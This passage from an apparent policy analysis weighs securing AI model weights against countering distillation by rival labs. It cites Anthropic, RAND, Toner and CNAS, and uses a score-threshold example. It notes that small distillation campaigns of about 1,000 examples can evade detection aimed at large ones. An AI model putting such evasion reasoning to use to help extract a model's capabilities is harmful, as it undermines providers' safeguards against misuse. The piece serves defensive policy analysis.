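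Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek's models were among the best in China, although Anthropic's first report counted far fewer exchanges for DeepSeek than for Moonshot or MiniMax. The much higher count for July weakens his example, but it is still a reason not to judge how much a company gained by the number of questions it asked.

The argument for protecting weights first is that whoever steals them has the whole model. RAND writes that theft would give an attacker nearly unrestrained ability to abuse it. Toner calls the models a company's "crown jewels" and says people in the field broadly agree that securing their weights should be the highest priority. She warns that a policy aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good if it took resources from more important work. Her example is staff looking for distillers instead of Chinese use of American models in cyberattacks.

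The threshold example helps explain why both views can seem obviously right. While the best student scores 54, distillation helps a rival's business more than its ability to cause mass harm, but a single theft would give the thief a model that scores 90. Protecting weights should then come first, even if theft is unlikely. Once a better teacher or base model lifts students above 60, every successful distiller has a dangerous model, and a provider that guards only its weights has left the easier route open. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how close the best students are to the threshold in biology or cyberattack, and the gap could easily differ between the two.

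The routes also differ in what additional spending on protection would achieve. RAND judged in 2024 that no available measures could stop the most capable states from stealing model weights in a top-priority operation. Better security can still stop criminals and insiders, who are more likely than a state to sell a stolen model or put it online, so the early improvements in security are unusually valuable. For distillation, the early improvements are probably in catching large campaigns, which does little to stop a group that wants only 1,000 examples.

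The two camps want many of the same things. Toner and CNAS both support clearer antitrust guidance on sharing information. Toner wants the guidance to cover security threats in general, so that companies could also warn each other about intruders and about customers who use their models for attacks.
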